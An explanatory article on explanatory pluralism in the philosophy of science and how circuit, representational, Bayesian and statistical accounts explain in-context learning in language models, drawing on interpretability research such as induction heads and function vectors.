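# Explanatory pluralism and the explanation of neural networks

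## What is explanatory pluralism, and how do its versions differ?

Explanatory pluralism is the view, in the philosophy of science, that explanations of different kinds, or at different levels, can all be good explanations of the same system without any replacing the others. The philosophers Robert McCauley and William Bechtel developed it in a debate about whether neuroscience would make psychology unnecessary, and Sandra Mitchell developed a version for biology. Since about 2021, researchers have also applied it to artificial neural networks. Pluralists disagree about whether scientists should combine the explanations and whether "levels" is the right word for them.

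### Kinds of explanation

When a smoke alarm goes off while somebody is frying onions, mechanistic, functional and statistical explanations of the noise can all be true. A mechanistic explanation cites the alarm's parts, what they do, and how their organisation produces the behaviour. Smoke drifts into a small chamber and scatters a beam of light onto a sensor, and the sensor's signal switches on a horn. A functional explanation cites the role that a part or capacity plays in what the whole system does. The alarm warns a household of fire, which requires it to detect smoke and then make a noise. One can give this explanation without knowing whether the alarm detects smoke with light or, as some models do, with radioactive material. A statistical explanation shows that the outcome was to be expected from regularities in a population. Alarms close to a stove often go off at mealtimes, and this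 one hangs two metres from a stove.

Philosophers of psychology work with a more exact notion, functional analysis, which goes back to Robert Cummins. Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, describes it as explaining a complex capacity by the organised set of simpler capacities it depends on. The pluralism of McCauley, Bechtel and Mitchell concerns theories in different sciences and models at different levels, and is not built on the list of mechanistic, functional and statistical explanation.

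Explanations of neural networks use some specialized terms. A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterward. Its activations are the numbers it computes from those weights and a particular input. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, an attention head is a component that moves information from one position in the text to another. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers believe carries out a task. An internal representation is a pattern of activations that stands for something, such as the language of the input, and that later computation uses.

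### Reduction and autonomy

Reductionists hold that lower-level theories could in principle replace higher-level ones. A "level" here is a level of analysis, meaning a tier in an ordering of the sciences. McCauley's *Explanatory Pluralism And The Co-Evolution Of Theories In Science* (1996) places the sciences that study small, simple and very common systems at the bottom. The systems become larger, rarer and more complex at each higher level, up to psychology and the social sciences.

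In the classical account, reducing a theory means deducing its laws from those of a lower-level theory. The deduction also requires bridge principles, which connect the terms of the two theories, and a statement of the conditions under which the connection holds. The usual example is the derivation of the laws of heat from the statistics of moving molecules, in which a bridge principle connects the temperature of a gas with the average kinetic energy of its molecules. If psychology could be reduced this way, keeping it would be a matter of convenience, because using it would save a great deal of calculation.

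Few real cases meet that standard, so the "New Wave" reductionists, Paul and Patricia Churchland and John Bickle, relaxed it. They require only that the lower-level theory yield a good approximation of the higher-level one and explain at least as much. They place pairs of theories on a continuum from near-perfect fit to no fit. At the no-fit end, scientists discard the worse theory, as chemists discarded the theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston once Lavoisier had explained combustion by oxygen. Patricia Churchland expected parts of psychology to be discarded too. In 1986 she wrote that "remembering stands to go the way of impetus", a medieval notion that physicists gave up centuries ago.

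Defenders of autonomy, such as Jerry Fodor, answer that the mapping will never succeed. Many physical arrangements can perform the same psychological function, just as smoke detectors can use either light or radioactive material, so no simple bridge principle links the function to one arrangement. Some of them conclude that psychologists can ignore the brain.

McCauley and Bechtel point out in *Explanatory Pluralism and The Heuristic Identity Theory* (2001) that these opponents share a premise. Both sides accept that psychology would be dispensable if it mapped neatly onto neuroscience, and they disagree only about whether it does. McCauley and Bechtel reject that premise. They also reject the New Wave idea that a higher-level theory must be discarded if the mapping is very bad.

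### Why a poor fit between levels does not eliminate a theory

Their argument depends on distinguishing theories that succeed one another within a science from theories that prevail at the same time in sciences at different levels.

Within a science, theories that explain the same things in incompatible ways are rivals, and scientists eventually drop one. The stock examples of elimination (phlogiston, caloric fluid, the crystalline spheres and the bodily humours) all come from such rivalries within a science, as do more recent cases such as geologists' replacement of a static crust with moving plates. If the old theory fits the new one fairly well, people keep using it to simplify calculations, as engineers do with Newton's mechanics, although it is strictly false.

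A poor fit between theories at different levels has had no such result. McCauley and Bechtel observe that over a century and a half no science with its own university departments, societies and journals disappeared because its main theories failed to map onto those of a more fundamental science. McCauley's explanation, which he takes from William Wimsatt, is that the harder a higher-level theory is to translate into lower-level terms, the harder it is to do without, because nobody has another practical way of handling the regularities it describes. A more detailed lower-level theory also does not always show the higher-level one to be wrong, since the higher-level theory sometimes sums up the effect of the details exactly.

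The historical record is good evidence of what scientists do, but weaker evidence that they are right to do it. Departments and funding can keep a theory going for reasons that have little to do with its merits, and McCauley and Bechtel themselves count institutional health among the things that protect a theory. The part of their case about evidence is more persuasive.

They hold that developments at one level exert "selection pressures" on developments at others, downwards as well as upwards. When theories at two levels conflict, researchers at both levels have reason to re-examine their own. Psychologists' findings are a good test of a model of the brain because psychologists arrived at them without that model in mind.

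McCauley's illustration is an early neural network, NETtalk, which Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built in the 1980s. It learned to turn English spelling into speech sounds, taking in seven letters at a time and producing the sound of the middle one. After 50,000 training trials, it got nearly 95 percent of the sounds right. To see whether it resembled human memory, Sejnowski and Rosenberg tested it for the spacing effect, a century-old finding that people retain material longer if they spread out their practice instead of cramming. They trained the network on twenty random letter strings, each paired with random sounds, and trained it on the pairs again after up to 40 ordinary words. They then tested its recall after a further gap of 2 to 64 words. As with people, widely spaced practice led to better recall at the longest gap, while cramming worked better for short-term retention.

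Sejnowski and Rosenberg then proposed an explanation based on how a network stores information. They presented it as an explanation at "a different level" rather than as a competitor to the two explanations that psychologists already had. They also wrote that where the network differs from human performance, modellers may well need a more detailed account of brain circuitry. Modellers would then be using a psychological finding to decide where to revise a lower-level theory.

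### Identities as guides to discovery

McCauley and Bechtel welcome claims that a mental process just *is* a brain process, though one might expect pluralists to distrust such claims. They draw their evidence from research on vision.

In the late nineteenth century, most investigators identified the brain's visual centre with the occipital lobe, at the back of the head, but David Ferrier argued for a different region. Settling the question took both behavioural and anatomical work, because a study of brain damage needs a behavioural test to show that the patient has lost sight rather than some other ability, and anatomy to show where the damage is. New bullets in the Russo-Japanese War left some soldiers blind in only part of the visual field, and the researcher Inouye was able to map the visual field onto the occipital lobe by matching their wounds to their blind areas.

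In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered by accident that cells in this region respond to bars of light at particular orientations. This supported the old identification but also undermined it, since detecting bars is only a small part of seeing. Researchers looking for the rest found an area called V4, where cells respond to wavelength, and another called MT, where they respond to the direction of motion. By 1994 researchers had counted at least thirty-three visual areas. Leslie Ungerleider and Mortimer Mishkin had meanwhile proposed that the brain processes where objects are and what they are in two separate streams. The psychologist Ulric Neisser used the two streams in a new theory of perception that combined psychological research programmes that had seemed to conflict.

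So the first identity was too simple, but it led to better ones. McCauley and Bechtel argue that a mere correlation would not have served as well. If two descriptions pick out one thing, whatever is true of it under one description is true of it under the other, so wherever the psychologists' description and the neuroscientists' description differ, researchers have something to investigate. For example, if normal activity in V4 *is* the processing of information about wavelength, then particular kinds of damage to V4 should disturb colour experience in particular ways, which researchers can check.

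Critics object that no observation could favour the identity over the corresponding correlation. McCauley and Bechtel grant the logical point but reply that scientists use identities as premises and judge them by the success of the hypotheses that follow. They contrast the vision case with the tradition that grew out of David Marr's work. Researchers in that tradition treated vision mainly as an information-processing problem, largely apart from research on the brain, and McCauley and Bechtel think they missed some of the central ideas. The comparison counts against ignoring the brain, but it is based on one history, and McCauley and Bechtel generalise from it only on the condition that it is representative.

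Accepting that a psychological process is identical to a brain process also leaves psychologists with most of their work still to do. For example, knowing which brain areas process vision does very little to explain how people combine sight and touch when they type.

### Partial models of one world

Mitchell (2023), in *The landscape of integrative pluralism*, bases her pluralism instead on the nature of scientific models. She starts from two assumptions that she takes to be built into science: everything that scientists study consists of physical parts, and there is one objective world. She denies that these assumptions imply that physics could in principle explain everything, writing that "physicalism should not be confused with physics-ism".

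Her reason is that every useful model leaves things out. A model that included every feature at every scale would amount to a duplicate of the system, and studying it would be little better than studying the system directly. Models in physics are partial in the same way as models in biology or economics. So there is no guarantee that one partial model will translate into another, because one modeller may leave out what another is studying.

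A protein is a chain of molecules that folds into the shape in which it does its work. Physicists model the folding through the thermodynamic properties of the different structures. They treat the surrounding water as uniform and include temperature and pressure as variables. Chemists describe the water more realistically, because the way parts of the chain attract or avoid water affects the bonding, but they leave out the other molecules found in a living cell. Biologists include those molecules, among them the "chaperones" that affect how proteins fold. All three groups agree that a protein is a material thing, but nobody can easily translate one model into another.

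The assumption that there is one world limits this pluralism. Mitchell requires that the accounts scientists accept, when stated as propositions, must not contradict each other. Taken literally, the physicists' and chemists' models in her own example fail this requirement, because one treats water as uniform and the other does not. The requirement is plausible only if it applies to what scientists assert about the protein and exempts simplifications that nobody believes. Mitchell's emphasis on idealisation suggests this reading, but it can be hard to tell a harmless simplification from a real disagreement, especially when two explanations lead to incompatible predictions.

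Mitchell calls her pluralism integrative because she wants scientists to combine their separate models when they explain a concrete phenomenon. McCauley and Bechtel put more weight on keeping the sciences somewhat apart, since findings from one level are a fair test of theories at another only if researchers reached them independently. Both versions allow reduction. Mitchell expects "moments of partial reductions", and McCauley and Bechtel regard the pursuit of reductions as the most powerful source of discovery between sciences.

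### Is a functional explanation an unfinished mechanistic one?

Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver, two philosophers of neuroscience, deny that psychology has a separate kind of explanation. In *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, a short announcement of their 2011 argument, Piccinini claims that a functional analysis is a mechanistic explanation with some of the structure left out, and that it becomes a full one once somebody fills in that structure. On this view, "it detects smoke and then makes a noise" is an incomplete version of the explanation that describes the smoke detector's chamber, light and horn.

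Barberis, in *Functional Analyses, Mechanistic Explanations, and Explanatory Tradeoffs*, finds three theses in their position: that functional and mechanistic explanations are of the same kind, that functional analysis is a variety of mechanistic explanation, and that functional analyses are unsatisfactory as they stand. Pluralists can accept much of this. The claim that psychologists and neuroscientists describe the same mechanisms, for example, is close to what McCauley and Bechtel say about identities. But pluralists cannot accept that a functional explanation is always defective until someone supplies the structural details.

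The usual reply is that an explanation that leaves out the structure is more general, because it covers every smoke alarm, whatever is inside. Rumana thinks that this works for explanations of types of behaviour but fails for explanations of a single event, where covering other cases is no advantage. Even for a single event, whether an explanation needs the structure depends on the question. *A tale of two explanatory styles in cognitive psychology* (Shapiro, 2019) defends functional analysis as a distinct kind of explanation and appeals to an experiment that Rumana also discusses. In 1969 Saul Sternberg gave people a list of numbers, waited, showed them a test number and asked whether it had been on the list. "Yes" took as long as "no". If people stopped searching when they found a match, "yes" should have been quicker on average, so Sternberg concluded that they check the whole list every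 time. This explains why "yes" was not quicker than "no", and naming the neurons that did the checking would not improve the explanation. Naming them could, however, help explain how a drug slows the search.

Rumana proposes that functional analysis is distinct because it depends on a task, to which some responses are better than others. If the situation determines which responses are correct, independently of the mechanism inside the person, then a functional analysis includes something that a description of the mechanism does not. For Rumana, the whole dispute depends on whether tasks are independent in this way.

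Pluralists may not need to settle that, because Sternberg's result gives them at least one question for which a functional explanation is complete. Neuroscientific evidence could still refute a functional explanation. Sternberg's, for example, would be false if neuroscientists found that the search stops at a match.

### Must scientists combine their explanations?

Deulofeu and Suárez (2023), in *Pluralism and Complexity Without Integration*, accept pluralism but object to integration as a general aim. Their clearest case is bone fracture, taken from Robert Batterman and Sara Green. At an intermediate scale, bone consists of a stiff tissue and a spongy tissue made of tiny struts, and this structure explains why elderly people and people with osteoporosis break bones more easily. At the scale of nanometres, bone consists of sheets of crystal, collagen and water. Models at that scale give the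 same density regardless of age or health, so adding them would not help a doctor identify who is at risk.

They also cite Melinda Fagan's study of research on stem cells, which can renew themselves and turn into other cell types. Most researchers in the field look for molecules they can manipulate. A minority builds abstract mathematical networks in search of general principles. The experimenters complain that the networks correspond to no real genes, and the modellers complain that the experiments yield no principles. A combined account would meet neither group's standards.

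Deulofeu and Suárez anticipate Mitchell's reply that integration always depended on the purpose. In one of her examples, someone who wants to rid a population of malaria can drain the swamps and ignore the genetics of sickle cells. Her procedure for models that give conflicting results is joint refinement. For example, when two laboratory methods yield different structures for the same protein, researchers trace the biases of each instrument and use each method to correct the other.

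Deulofeu and Suárez do not call these answers wrong, but they conclude that integration depends on whether the researchers share aims and standards of explanation. That seems right, and it means Mitchell can no longer presume that the combined account is generally the better one, though her points about partial models and about contradiction still hold.

Deulofeu and Suárez also claim that integration is sometimes impossible, which is harder to accept. They argue that in certain systems the structure of the network alone governs what happens, and the parts have no causal role of their own. In support, they note that the same mathematics describes things as different as ecosystems, tornadoes and the World Wide Web. But when a model omits the nature of the parts, it follows only that the modellers did not need it for their predictions. What they left out may still affect the system, which is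 also Mitchell's point about partial models. Deulofeu and Suárez concede that this part of their argument is schematic.

### Levels or styles?

Potochnik and Sanches de Oliveira are pluralists, but in *Patterns in cognitive phenomena and pluralism of explanatory styles* they say they think talk of levels has confused the debate. To explain criminal behaviour, for example, neuroscientists look for signs of aggression and impulsiveness in brain scans, personality psychologists study antisocial personality disorder, and others study the surroundings in which crimes happen or the dynamics of groups. Calling these "levels" suggests that what one field studies makes up, or carries out, what the next field studies. Bickle expressed a similar view when he wrote that if poverty influences behaviour, one must be able to trace it down to biochemical mechanisms. Poverty may *cause* changes in biochemical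 pathways, but those pathways are not parts of poverty, and a cause is not at a higher level than its effect.

Potochnik and Sanches de Oliveira speak of explanatory styles instead. Each style captures a causal pattern, meaning what depends on what and over what range of cases, and which pattern explains depends partly on what the researchers want to know. Integration therefore has a drawback beyond the time it takes, because extra causal detail, even when true, can hide the pattern of interest. They deny that this makes explanation a matter of taste, since an explanation fails if the pattern does not exist or is not responsible for the phenomenon. Critics can also fairly object that a real pattern is unimportant. For example, a gene variant may be linked to starting smoking when other research would do far more for public health.

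A defender of levels can answer with the example of vision. V4 is part of the visual system, and processing wavelength is part of seeing, so the lower-level account does concern components of what the higher-level account describes. Potochnik and Sanches de Oliveira accept that levels of organisation exist and that one investigation sometimes deals with a component of what another studies, but they think this is uncommon in cognitive science. The remaining disagreement is about how often the picture of levels fits, which has to be settled case by case. Neural networks contain relations of both sorts. An attention head is part of the network whose behaviour it helps to produce, while the training data are an earlier cause of the network's weights and not part of the network at any level.

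## What do different kinds of explanation say about one behaviour of a network?

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Given the pairs "hot, cold" and "tall, short" and then the word "fast", a language model will usually continue with "slow" without being told to give opposites. Researchers have explained this ability in terms of circuits, internal representations, probability theory and the statistics of the training data. The first three describe the network at different levels of abstraction. A circuit explanation describes individual components, while a probabilistic one treats the whole network as a predictor and leaves out its internals.

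Researchers also measure the ability in two ways. Some measure few-shot accuracy, which is how often a model gives the right answer after a few worked examples. Others compare the model's loss early and late in a long passage. Loss is a measure of error that is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. The two measures can disagree because a model can have lower loss late in a passage by reusing names and phrases, without working out any task.

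### Copying a pattern

A circuit account explains which components produce the behaviour and how they work together. The best-known one comes from Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, who proposed that one small circuit might be responsible for most in-context learning. The circuit continues a sequence "A B … A" with "B". Suppose a story mentions Ada Okafor, and some pages later the name "Ada" comes up again. If each name is a single token (the unit of text that a model processes), the circuit works like this:

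1. An attention head in an early layer copies into each position some information about the token just before it. The position of "Okafor" now holds a record that "Ada" preceded it.
2. At the second "Ada", an attention head in a later layer, the induction head, matches the current token against those records. The match is at "Okafor", so the head draws most of its information from that position.
3. The induction head copies the token it finds there, which makes "Okafor" a more probable continuation.

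The circuit works for any A and B, even random tokens that never occurred together in training, so it is not a stored list of common phrases. Olsson and colleagues suspected that the same heads also complete looser patterns, in which the earlier A and B only resemble the later ones. This might be how a copying circuit handles a task such as translation.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 transformers and removed attention heads more than 50,000 times. In small models, removing the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning as measured by loss. In models of every size with more than one layer, induction heads formed early in training, just as in-context learning suddenly improved. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too. The evidence for large models was mostly correlational,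 and the paper presented its general claim about induction heads as a hypothesis.

A description that lists only attention heads may also be incomplete. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that removing the strongest induction head from small models damaged their copying, but that removing the MLP block in the same layer, which processes each position separately, did at least as much damage. In Pythia-70M, the drop was 2.16 for the MLP block and 1.41 for the head.

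### A vector that stands for the task

In the opposites example, "slow" does not appear in the prompt, so the network cannot produce it by literal copying. A representational account explains what the network carries over from the examples to the new word. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for an internal state that stands for the task itself.

Todd and colleagues gave the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J many prompts with examples of one task, such as giving opposites, and recorded each attention head's average output at the end of the prompt. Next they shuffled the answers, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task, and ran the model again with one head's output replaced by its average from the intact prompts. If the right answer became more probable, that head was carrying information about the task. They tested every head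 this way and kept the ten of the 448 heads with the largest average effect across tasks. For each task, they then added up those ten heads' average outputs and called the sum a function vector.

They then added the vector to the activations about a third of the way through the network while it processed a single word with no examples. Over six tasks, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 5.5 to 57.5 percent. For the largest model they tested, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, it rose from 8.2 to 83.8 percent. They used only words the model already got right with ten examples, so these figures measure how much of the few-shot ability the vector restores. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After a phrase like 'The word "x", means', GPT-J produced the opposite of the word 1.5 percent of the time without the vector for opposites and 55 percent with it.

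The vector had much less effect in late layers. Todd and colleagues infer that it triggers further computation that finds the answer, rather than containing the answer itself. This account doesn't explain how the later layers get from "opposites" and "fast" to "slow".

The result does not seem to depend on how the heads were chosen. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) also obtains function vectors, but it ranks heads by how far their output on a task's prompts differs from what one would expect on general text, without searching for causal effects. Function vectors are probably not the only representation of a task, though. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) identifies a different kind in a Llama 3.1 model, and largely different heads carry it.

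The experiment supports different conclusions under different definitions of representation. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish internal states that carry information, states that hold useful information in a form the system could use, and states that the system uses. Adding a function vector to a prompt shows that later layers can use it. Testing whether a model relies on the vector when the prompt contains real examples requires removing it.

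### Which heads does few-shot learning depend on?

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared two explanations of in-context learning, one based on induction heads and the other on function vectors. In 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, they scored every head on how strongly it behaved as an induction head and on how much it contributed to function vectors. The top 2 percent on each score were mostly different heads. The two groups did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15 percent in the other five.

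They then disabled heads, replacing each one's output with its average, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. Removing either kind reduced accuracy, but removing function-vector heads reduced it more. This comparison was confounded because in most models the typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95 percent of all heads, so removing a large batch of induction heads also removed function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still caused a large drop in accuracy.

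The result was reversed on the loss measure that Olsson and colleagues had used. In models with more than 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads, though the gap shrank as the models grew.

So the induction-head account was wrong as the main explanation of few-shot learning in larger models, but it still answers a different question, which is why models predict later text better. A newer study, *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), reports the same split in three more models. It also finds that the damage from removing induction heads keeps growing further into the text, while the damage from removing function-vector heads levels off.

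The split may not hold for every kind of input. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) finds that, in a model that handles both speech and text, removing the heads that best match repeated patterns substantially reduces in-context learning. Some of those heads may also carry function vectors, which is the confound Yin and Steinhardt found in text models.

In the Pythia models, whose developers saved copies throughout training, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had scored high on induction earlier in training, and Yin and Steinhardt found no head that made the opposite change. They conjecture that learning induction helps models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider the possibility that these heads do both jobs and that their induction scores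 fall only because their attention is more divided. Removing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still develop would help test the conjecture.

However, few-shot accuracy starts to rise when the induction heads appear, long before function-vector heads are strong. Function vectors therefore cannot fully explain how the ability begins, even if they explain most of it in the finished model.

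### Inferring the task

A Bayesian account explains why three examples should work better than one, which the other two accounts do not. It treats in-context learning as inference about which task produced the examples.

Suppose that before any examples the odds are 9 to 1 against the task being "give the opposite", and that each pair in the prompt is three times as likely if that is the task as if it is not. Each example then multiplies the odds in favour by three. The odds are 3 to 1 against after one example, 1 to 1 after two, and 3 to 1 in favour after three, a probability of 75 percent. A Bayesian predictor averages its predictions for each possible task, weighted by the task's probability. If "slow" has a probability of 0.9 when the task is opposites and 0.1 when it is not, adding three examples to the prompt and changing nothing else raises its overall probability from 0.18 to 0.70.

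This is a functional explanation, because it shows what inferring the task contributes to predicting the next token. It is also a behavioural one, because researchers test it by comparing its predictions with the model's outputs.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tested a version of it that also covers training. They trained transformers from scratch in three artificial settings: drawing balls from urns, fitting straight-line relationships, and labelling items. In the urn setting, they created urns with different mixtures of balls, and each training sequence was a series of draws from one urn. There are two good ways to predict the next ball. One is to assume the urn is one from training and work out which (the *memorising* predictor). The other is to assume any mixture is possible and estimate it from the balls drawn so far (the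 *generalising* predictor). Memorising gives better predictions on the training urns, but only generalising works well on a new urn.

The networks mostly behaved like one predictor or the other. With few urns they memorised, and with many they generalised. With an intermediate number they generalised first and switched to memorising later, which is odd if one thinks of training as steady progress towards generality. Wurgaft and colleagues explain all of this as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity:

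log-odds of memorising over generalising = γN^(1−α)ΔL − ΔK

Here N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training data, and ΔK is the penalty for its greater complexity. They estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. Early in training N is small, so the penalty outweighs the advantage in loss and the simpler, generalising predictor is favoured. As N grows, the advantage in loss counts for more and eventually outweighs the penalty. With many urns there is more to memorise and memorising lowers the loss by less, so the switch comes very late.

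In the formula, the adjustable numbers α and γ govern how fast evidence builds up, and a third, β, is an exponent inside ΔK that sets how heavily complexity counts. After fitting these numbers to some of the training conditions, Wurgaft and colleagues predicted the networks' outputs in others as well. Averaged over many variations in network width, sequence length and task size, the fit was an R² of 0.97 (where 1 is perfect) for the straight-line tasks, a rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns, and an agreement of 0.92 for labelling. The formula also implied that the time before memorising takes over would grow more than proportionally with the number of tasks. It did, although the last two measurements deviated from the predicted curve.

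That is a lot to get from three numbers without examining any weights. But these settings have two obvious strategies whose predictions can be calculated exactly. The same test would be much harder on a language model, because nobody has a list of the tasks in its training text. Wurgaft and colleagues also tested the formula only on sequences from the training tasks. A good fit does not show that any component computes odds, since very different mechanisms could produce the same outputs.

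### What the training data contribute

A statistical account explains which regularities in the training data make the ability likely to appear. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, varied those regularities one at a time. They used 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence showed eight characters with their labels and then one more, which the network had to label. A character normally kept the same label throughout training, so the network could succeed by memorising. In "bursty" sequences, the final character had already appeared three times, so the network could also find the label in the sequence. To test in-context learning, they randomly assigned labels to characters that were not in the training data.

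Networks trained on a larger share of bursty sequences learned better in context but memorised worse. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, had the same effect. In-context learning also improved when one character could have several labels or when different people had drawn it. Networks did both kinds of learning well only when a few characters were very common and most were rare, with a skew close to that of words in many natural languages.

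Recurrent networks, an older design, did not learn in context from the same data even with as many parameters. The data therefore explain the ability only together with the architecture, so the circuit account is needed too. An induction head is useful only if A recurs and B tends to follow it. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) splits burstiness into how often a pair recurs and how reliably its second item follows its first. It speculates that induction heads need a threshold frequency between 0.1 and 0.2 and a threshold reliability between 0.1 and 0.15. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that induction heads emerge later when contexts are longer, and suggests that burstiness might help by bringing related items closer together.

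With repetition alone, a network may learn the shortcut of copying whatever label is nearby. According to *Contrast Matters* (2026), contrast between the examples within a context prevents this. Chan and colleagues had guarded against a similar shortcut by including a second character three times in every bursty sequence.

The data need not come from people. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) describes a model that learned from sequences generated by self-play and then improved on six in-context tasks. A model trained on sequences from a fixed artificial grammar became good at recalling pairs but improved only slightly on the other five tasks. This resembles the split between induction heads and function vectors, because a network can become good at retrieving what it has just seen without becoming good at learning tasks in general.

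### Where the accounts meet

Chan and colleagues noticed that in-context learning sometimes faded as training went on. Their statistical account did not explain why, but the Bayesian one does, since it implies that memorising can overtake the simpler strategy of generalising given enough training. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula also corrected an earlier claim by Allan Raventós and colleagues that a transformer trained on enough different tasks only gets closer to the generalising predictor. The formula implies that even such a transformer drifts slowly towards memorising, and Wurgaft and colleagues observed this drift.

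Evidence about components suggests that the Bayesian account may hold approximately for a network's behaviour overall but not on every task. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found that some candidate function-vector heads support the correct answer while others suppress it. Removing the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and task family. If the models had been making the best possible inference on those tasks, removing parts should not have helped. The Bayesian account could still hold overall, because a network that does well across all its training data may do worse than it could on particular tasks, and Wang found that the same heads can support correct answers elsewhere.

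One could go further and say that the function vector *is* the network's current estimate of the task. McCauley and Bechtel would approve of proposing this identity, since researchers can derive tests from it. If the identity holds, the vector should get stronger with each example in step with the odds, and examples that fit two tasks equally well should produce a mixture of the two tasks' vectors.

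### A taxonomy of explanations

*Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, sorts explanations along four axes: level of organisation, mode of analysis, temporal scope and scope of generalisation. It applies these axes to research on in-context learning and on grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to generalise long after it has memorised its training data.

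Explanations of a network can differ in their level of organisation, as an account of attention heads differs from an account of the whole network's predictions. Explanations at the same level can also differ in their mode of analysis. Olsson and colleagues and Todd and colleagues both studied attention heads, but Olsson's group asked what operation the heads carry out, while Todd's group asked what their outputs represent.

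Temporal scope matters because the finished network alone can give a misleading picture of how it developed. In *How a model got its weights*, Trott argues for studying how training produces a model as well as the resulting model. Someone who examined only the final Pythia models would see two mostly separate sets of heads, and would have no reason to suspect that many heads in one set used to behave like those in the other.

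Research on in-context learning is perhaps weakest on scope of generalisation, which is how widely an explanation applies. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that the field lacks principles for predicting which models will share a mechanism. For example, in Yin and Steinhardt's smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy. A researcher who studied only that model would have had no reason to expect that induction heads would hardly matter in models a hundred times larger.

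## Should circuits, representations or behaviour come first?

In-context learning has several good explanations, but each took a different kind of work, and researchers with limited time must choose which kind to do first. They disagree about which level of abstraction to start at. Some argue for a network's components, such as single neurons, others for its internal representations, and others for its behaviour, meaning the outputs of the whole network. Researchers often confuse the question of where to start with the question of which description really explains what the network does, but most of the good arguments are about where to start.

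### Looking for the true parts

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour by the mechanisms inside it. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) describe one way of doing this, reverse engineering, in which researchers split the network into simpler parts, hypothesise what each part does, and test those hypotheses. Sharkey and colleagues ask how best to carve a network "at its joints", a metaphor that suggests the right places to cut exist before anyone looks for them.

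The best reason to start with circuits or representations is that a network can reach familiar answers by an unfamiliar method. Some image models identified fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Testing the models on photographs without anglers would have exposed this shortcut, but only someone who had already thought of fingers would have known to try it. A small transformer learned to do modular addition (arithmetic that wraps round, as on a clock face) with Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Anyone who looked only at its outputs would have seen correct sums, and researchers understood the method only in retrospect.

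Neurons, attention heads and layers are poor units of analysis. A single neuron or attention head often responds to several unrelated things, and one representation may spread over several layers. Many researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders, additional networks that re-express activations as combinations of a few "features" from a long list. They hope that each feature stands for one thing.

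Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say that such research should produce explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A model-level explanation covers the network itself and leaves out the software around it, such as the search tools a chatbot can call. An ontic explanation cites things that exist in the network, not convenient fictions. A causal-mechanistic explanation follows the process from cause to effect without gaps, and a falsifiable one could be proved wrong by a test.

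The induction-head explanation of copying meets all four criteria fairly well. The heads exist, researchers can trace the order in which they work, and removing them should damage copying if the explanation is right. The Bayesian explanation of in-context learning fails because it describes no causal chain through the network. This doesn't make it a bad explanation, since Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the criteria to define a field, and they add that interpretability research outside that field can also be useful.

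They also make the stronger claim that a trained network contains an idealised explanation of its own behaviour for researchers to extract. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer, so matching the outputs is not enough. Researchers searching for components therefore have a definite target and can reject explanations that merely sound plausible.

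But Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the best explanation depends on what its user already understands and wants to do. Someone who needs a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs much more precision than someone who wants to steer a model roughly. They also concede that people deal with whole systems, including tools and sampling methods, whose behaviour the network alone may not explain. So researchers can use faithfulness to rule out an explanation at a given level of precision, but they have to choose that level on other grounds.

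### Working from the top down

Hendrycks and Hiscott think most of this effort is misplaced. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they argue that neural networks are complex systems, in which huge numbers of weakly connected parts produce patterns that no part shows alone. Scientists usually study such systems from the top down, as meteorologists do when they forecast the weather without tracking individual molecules.

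They argue partly that any usable explanation of an advanced model leaves out a great deal, because the model's weights take up terabytes while an explanation that a person can work with is perhaps a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far smaller model would probably have been enough. The omissions include the rare cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, which are often the ones that matter for safety.

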